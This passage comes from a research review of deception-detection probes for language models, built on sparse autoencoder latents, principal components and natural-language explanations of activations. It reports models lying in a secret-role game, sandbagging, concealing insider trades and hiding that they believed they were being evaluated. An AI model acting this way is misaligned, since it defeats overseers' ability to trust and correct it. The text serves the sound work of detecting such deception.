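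Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these. The loss from reconstruction shows that the SAE failed to preserve something useful, which suggests that its latents were unclean or incomplete. A better SAE might fix that. But if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts, the problem would remain however good the SAE became. Marks raised a similar objection in the exchange with Nanda. Removing the latents for spurious correlations could also help, but the researchers had already removed many such correlations from the data, and the SAE probes still did worse.

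### Latents that are narrower than they seem

Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern on simpler tasks. They trained probes on plenty of balanced data and tested each on 300 examples that differed from the training set. Three of the eight tests used text translated into another language, three changed the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tasks. They compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on activations, because validation examples from the original data wouldn't reliably show which would transfer better. Logistic regression did better overall, and the SAE probe was often clearly worse.

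One test was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

This latent wasn't spurious, since it responded to exactly the phrase the researchers wanted to detect. But it was specific to English, which they couldn't have discovered from a training set of English texts. Removing irrelevant latents from SAE probes recovered only a small part of the lost performance in these tests, so the researchers concluded that the main problem was relevant latents that didn't generalise. A latent that fires on every instructed lie could similarly fail to detect other kinds of deception.

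SAE latents aren't always this narrow. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, the SAE probe transferred better than the dense one to biology questions in other languages and encodings. Goodfire's SAE probe also did better going from artificial messages to real ones. Whether latents carry over seems to depend on the SAE and the concept, so it is hard to predict for deception.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They trained probes on about 2,000 questions about short passages. The passages answered only half of the questions. On similar questions, the best single latents were right about 80 percent of the time and the dense probe about 90 percent.

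Neither the dense probe nor the probes on sparse autoencoder latents were reliable on other datasets. Some latents matched the dense probe on another set of passages, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining more latents improved accuracy on the original kind of question but didn't beat the best single latent on the others.

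Heindrich and colleagues also looked for latents using labels from the other datasets. They found good latents for several of these datasets, but they weren't the ones selected using the original training set. So the SAE had learned useful features for those datasets, but the standard selection procedure had missed them.

### Finding the directions that transfer

An experiment on deception suggests that favouring a few features can work if someone chooses the right ones. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a dense probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception. The probe's AUCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tasks and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

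They then reduced the activations to their 100 largest principal components and used labelled examples from the new task to search for a small subset that transferred well. The probe still learned its weights from role-played deception alone. With about 15 components, its AUC on the harder insider-trading task rose from 0.706 to 0.929. With about 14, its AUC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. The role-played examples were therefore enough to set the weights once the probe was limited to suitable components.

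Choosing those directions was much harder without labels for the new task. Yoo and Skapars tried keeping the components that the original probe had weighted most heavily, but this transferred no better than using all the activations. The standard SAE recipe has a similar weakness, since it also selects the features that best separate the staged examples. Choosing components based on a language model's descriptions of them closed part of the gap, which suggests that information other than labels might guide the selection.

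The experiment used principal components rather than SAE latents, and it covered only one model and one source of staged lies. These scores are also optimistic because the search used labels that an investigator wouldn't have. But the experiment separates choosing the features from setting their weights, which the standard recipe combines, and the choice of features was the main limit on transfer.

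A more varied training set can also weaken the link between deception and any one kind of staging. Hollinsworth and colleagues combined 28 groups of examples in the FIBS dataset and trained larger probes that read activations from several layers and many tokens. They then tested the probes on two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, though only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the largest probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. Cooney and colleagues had found simpler dense probes largely ineffective on hidden goals of this kind. The new probes differed in both training data and design, so variety alone may not explain the improvement, but they used raw activations rather than SAE features.

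## Can features be chosen by their descriptions instead of by labels?

Descriptions can replace some of the labelled lies used in the standard recipe. A person or a language model reads a description of what each latent responds to, then keeps the latents that seem relevant, based on what is already known about deception, and removes the rest. In one experiment, descriptions helped a deception probe generalize to a new task, although its features didn't come from an SAE.

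Using descriptions to narrow the field first could greatly reduce the number of labels needed, as the earlier calculation of lucky matches shows. With 16,384 latents that each fire on 2.5 percent of texts, about ten wrong latents would be expected to fit the labels on two lies and two honest replies perfectly. If descriptions first narrow the field to 50 latents, the expected number falls to 0.03. But this works only if the right latent is among the 50, because adding labels can't recover a latent that the reader discarded over a wrong description.

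In the best case, a single latent has the description "the model is lying", and an investigator can build a detector without any confirmed lies. Honest replies are enough to set the cut-off, for example at the value that only 1 percent of them exceed. But the investigator still needs confirmed lies to measure how many the detector catches, and five are too few for a precise estimate. A detector that catches all five could still have a true detection rate as low as 55 percent, since a detector with that rate would catch all five about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

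### How latents get their descriptions

An SAE has too many latents for people to describe by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model under study and save the passages where a latent activates most strongly. They show these passages to another language model, which describes what the passages have in common.

Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the best single latent for each of their classification tasks. Some descriptions matched the task, but others were wrong or pointed to a quirk of the data:

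| Task | AUC of the latent | Automatic description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a historical figure is male | 0.892 | references to female individuals |
| Whether a place is in Italy | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Whether a headline is clickbait | 0.967 | events, activities or items in particular places |
| Whether ChatGPT wrote a text | 0.816 | statistical or numerical data |
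| Whether a news story is in a given category | 0.990 | mathematical or programming notation |

Anyone choosing latents by description would have discarded the Italy latent, which was nearly perfect. The ChatGPT latent responds to full stops, but its description doesn't mention them. The news latent also separated short texts from long ones perfectly, and the researchers concluded that it was responding to length.

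Descriptions based on a latent's strongest firings also don't show where it fails to fire. The strongest-firing passages for the "starts with s" latent would still be full of words starting with "s", even though it didn't fire on "short".

A latent's description also depends on which text is searched. Feng (2026) points out in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* that a search can find only what the collection contains. Ordinary web text may contain few passages that put a model in the state it is in when it misleads a user. If so, the description of a latent for that state would be based on whatever other text activates it.

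Feng instead trains a language model to write text that activates a given direction. The reward is the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations the text produces, so training requires no labels, and anyone can check the result by running the text through the model under study. The Qwen3.6-27B version activated 89 percent of the SAE features held out from its training. In most of the languages and subject areas held out for testing, it also beat a search through 10 million tokens. An investigator could use such text to check whether a feature described as "deception" fires on lies or on stories about liars.

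### Latents labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with descriptions like "deception" fire when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the Fascist side. An invented transcript puts the model in that role just as the other players demand to know its side. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

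The researchers then examined latents from the *Gemma Scope* SAEs during these lies. Four latents, described as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive in most of the examples. Only a latent described as "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

One plausible explanation is that the four latents respond to text about deception, which is common on the web, rather than to the model's own decision to deceive. The secrecy latent may not detect lies either, because a game about secret roles could make it fire whether or not the model lies.

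DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering, which means forcing a latent's value up or down while the model writes. In a version of the game with Snails and Slugs, they tried adjusting more than 100 deception-related latents, but Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the Slugs' leader. The same technique did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The failure to stop the lie is weaker evidence about detection, because a latent can indicate a lie without causing it.

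A second experiment, on insider trading, gave more hopeful results without using descriptions. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts and sorted its replies by whether it carried out the trade. In plots of the SAE activations, the trades and the refusals formed separate groups. DeLeeuw and colleagues call these activations "unlabeled" because they lack descriptions, but they still used the category of each reply to find the latents that differed most.

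Those latents had descriptions such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". A reply that places a trade naturally contains such material, but a refusal may not. The experiment therefore shows that SAE activations can separate trading from refusing, which is a different task from separating lies from honest replies.

### Removing a misleading cue without labels for it

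Researchers can also use descriptions to correct a classifier already trained on labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, SHIFT. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A dataset of staged lies has the same flaw if every lie follows an instruction to deceive.

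SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Read the passages that activate the most important latents, and judge whether each latent is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

For the first step, the contribution of a latent a on a text x is:

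effect(a) = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is the classifier's loss, so a large positive effect means the classifier does worse without the latent. Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run for every latent, so the researchers approximated them all together using gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in each latent.

They found 67 important latents and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. The researchers used no gender labels to make these judgements. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, 50 percent is the ideal score for gender, since it means that the classifier's output reveals nothing about it:

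| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. When the researchers instead used gender labels to choose which 55 latents to remove, accuracy on profession was the same as with the human judgements, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9 percent.

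Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. That comparison may be worth repeating in larger models, since Tigges and colleagues reported in November 2026 that neurons can be described concisely.

### Deleting words instead of latents

A much simpler method does equally well on the biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a probe trained without an SAE on the same biased data after pronouns and gendered titles were removed. At layer 1 of the model, the probe reached 93.7 percent accuracy on profession and 89.2 percent in the worst group. At layer 4, which the original classifier used, accuracy was 86.5 percent.

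The post also shows that SHIFT worked largely by removing information about individual words. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE applied right after the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. Removing only those ten gave 85.6 percent accuracy and 72.3 percent in the worst group, compared with 84 percent and 58.5 percent when only the other 45 were removed.

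Deleting words requires knowing which words carry the misleading cue, while reading latents can reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. Deleting words is also harder to apply to deception. An investigator could delete the instruction to deceive from a staged transcript and rerun the model on the edited text. But the model would then be reading a lie it had not been instructed to tell, and its activations might not resemble those of a model that is deceiving someone.

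Marks accepted that the result makes SHIFT less likely to work on harder tasks, but not that it undermines the argument for the method. Once researchers know about a misleading cue, SHIFT lets them remove it without labelled data that separates the cue from the intended concept, and few other techniques can do this. Marks therefore considered choosing latents based on human understanding of them a fair test of interpretability, unlike limiting a probe to a few latents.

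Someone replying to Marks doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because developers could instead put the same effort into creating data that separates the two. For deception, such data would include lies that a model tells without being instructed to, which researchers have had trouble eliciting. The post on word deletion proposes using SHIFT to improve Apollo's deception probe, which would be a much more relevant test than the biographies.

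### Letting a language model rank the latents

Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model judge features by their descriptions, to try to help SAE probes transfer to altered data. They chose three tasks on which the probes had transferred badly: recognising the phrase "living room" after translation into French, recognising politicians among historical figures whose names had been altered, and deciding whether a passage answers a question, using a harder version of a standard test.

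For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest difference in means on the original training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance, knowing how the test data would differ. The researchers then compared a probe that used only the top-ranked latent with one that used all eight:

| Task | Change in AUC from keeping one latent instead of eight |
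|---|---|
| "Living room" in French | +0.024 |
| Question answering | +0.052 |
| Politicians | −0.077 |

The paper's text describes the third change as an increase, but this appears to be a mistake, because according to the next sentence the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists the task as the one where pruning failed. If the change is a decrease, the three changes average almost exactly zero.

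The "living room" task shows why o1's ranking was only partly useful. The latent it ranked first is the English-only one described earlier, which had an AUC of 0.640 on the French texts. The latent it ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, did slightly better at 0.648. Among the other seven latents, o1's ranking agreed fairly well with their AUCs (a rank correlation of 0.75), but including the last one lowers the correlation to 0.17. Its description may be wrong, or the latent may respond to some quirk of the test texts.

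This method can't select a latent that the labels missed, because o1 was given only the eight that best separated the original training data. A probe for spontaneous lies would have the same limitation if its latents were shortlisted using staged lies.

### Choosing transferable directions for a deception probe

Yoo and Skapars found that a small set of principal components, chosen using labels from the new task, transferred much better than the full activations. They then tried to find a good set without those labels. They had a language model judge every candidate direction, not just those that best separated the training data.

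Their training data came from 371 role-play replies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o labelled 172 as deceptive, 59 as honest and 140 as ambiguous, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. They averaged the activations at layer 15 over each reply and computed the 100 largest principal components.

For each component, the researchers collected the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast between the two groups and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the direction would be for detecting deception in other settings. The researchers prompted it to give low scores to directions that mainly reflected wording or the particular task. No component scored above 6. Because the ratings were noisy, they ran the scoring twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

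They then trained a logistic regression on the role-play labels using only those 19 components. The AUCs were:

| Input to the probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing features by their descriptions recovered 78 percent of the possible gain on insider-trading reports and 25 percent on sandbagging. A third task, in which the model confirms or denies having used inside information, was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it.

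The improvement didn't come just from using fewer dimensions. The 19 components with the largest variance did much worse on both tasks in the table, and so did the 81 components that weren't chosen.

The descriptions suggest why the method helped more with insider trading than with sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers on a test. One high-scoring component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and another tracked hedging and defensive, public-relations-style wording. A trader hiding the reason for a trade is likely to deny, deflect or hedge, but a sandbagging model has nothing to deny. Yoo and Skapars themselves attribute the smaller gain to sandbagging being the task least like the training data.

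GPT-5-mini's output also included the caveat that honest people deny and hedge for legitimate reasons, so a probe that relies on these components may flag honest replies as deceptive in other settings.

Its ratings were only a rough guide to which components transfer. The label-based search selected five components for more than one task, and three of them scored 6. If 19 of the 100 components had that score, five chosen at random would include three or more of them about 5 percent of the time, so the agreement is suggestive but not strong. One of the other two, which contrasted language about medical leave with language about projects, scored only 3 because it looked specific to the role-play scenarios, but the label-based search had selected it for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging.

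This is the best evidence that descriptions can replace labelled examples of the kind of deception an investigator wants to catch. The probe still learned its weights from 231 labelled replies, though, all from staged role-play. The researchers didn't test whether descriptions would also help with only five labelled replies.

The gain doesn't depend on an SAE either. Computing principal components requires no labels and far less data and computing power than training an SAE. The researchers used an SAE only to help decide how many components to consider. They kept the first 100 because components with larger variance lined up more closely with SAE latents, which they took as a sign that these components would be easier to describe. SAE latents might work better than principal components with the same selection method, because each latent is supposed to match a single concept, but this experiment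 didn't compare them.

### Turning activations into text

A newer approach produces a description of each activation vector directly, so there is no fixed list of features to choose from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation vector into a written explanation, and the second predicts the original vector from that explanation alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. This resembles an SAE, except that the vector passes through text instead of a short list of active latents.

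The training uses no labels for deception or anything else. A person or another language model can search the explanations for signs that the model plans to mislead someone, without needing examples of lies to start. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the explanations did better than those using other methods.

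The explanations can still be wrong, because training rewards reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward truth. An explanation that mentions deception might reflect a conversation about deception rather than an actual lie, as the "deception" latents in the party game may have done. Feng's generated text is easier to check, since running it through the model shows whether it activates the direction, but someone still has to work out what the text has in common with a lie.

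In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into monitoring activations. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, reading their outputs may become a less effective way to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.
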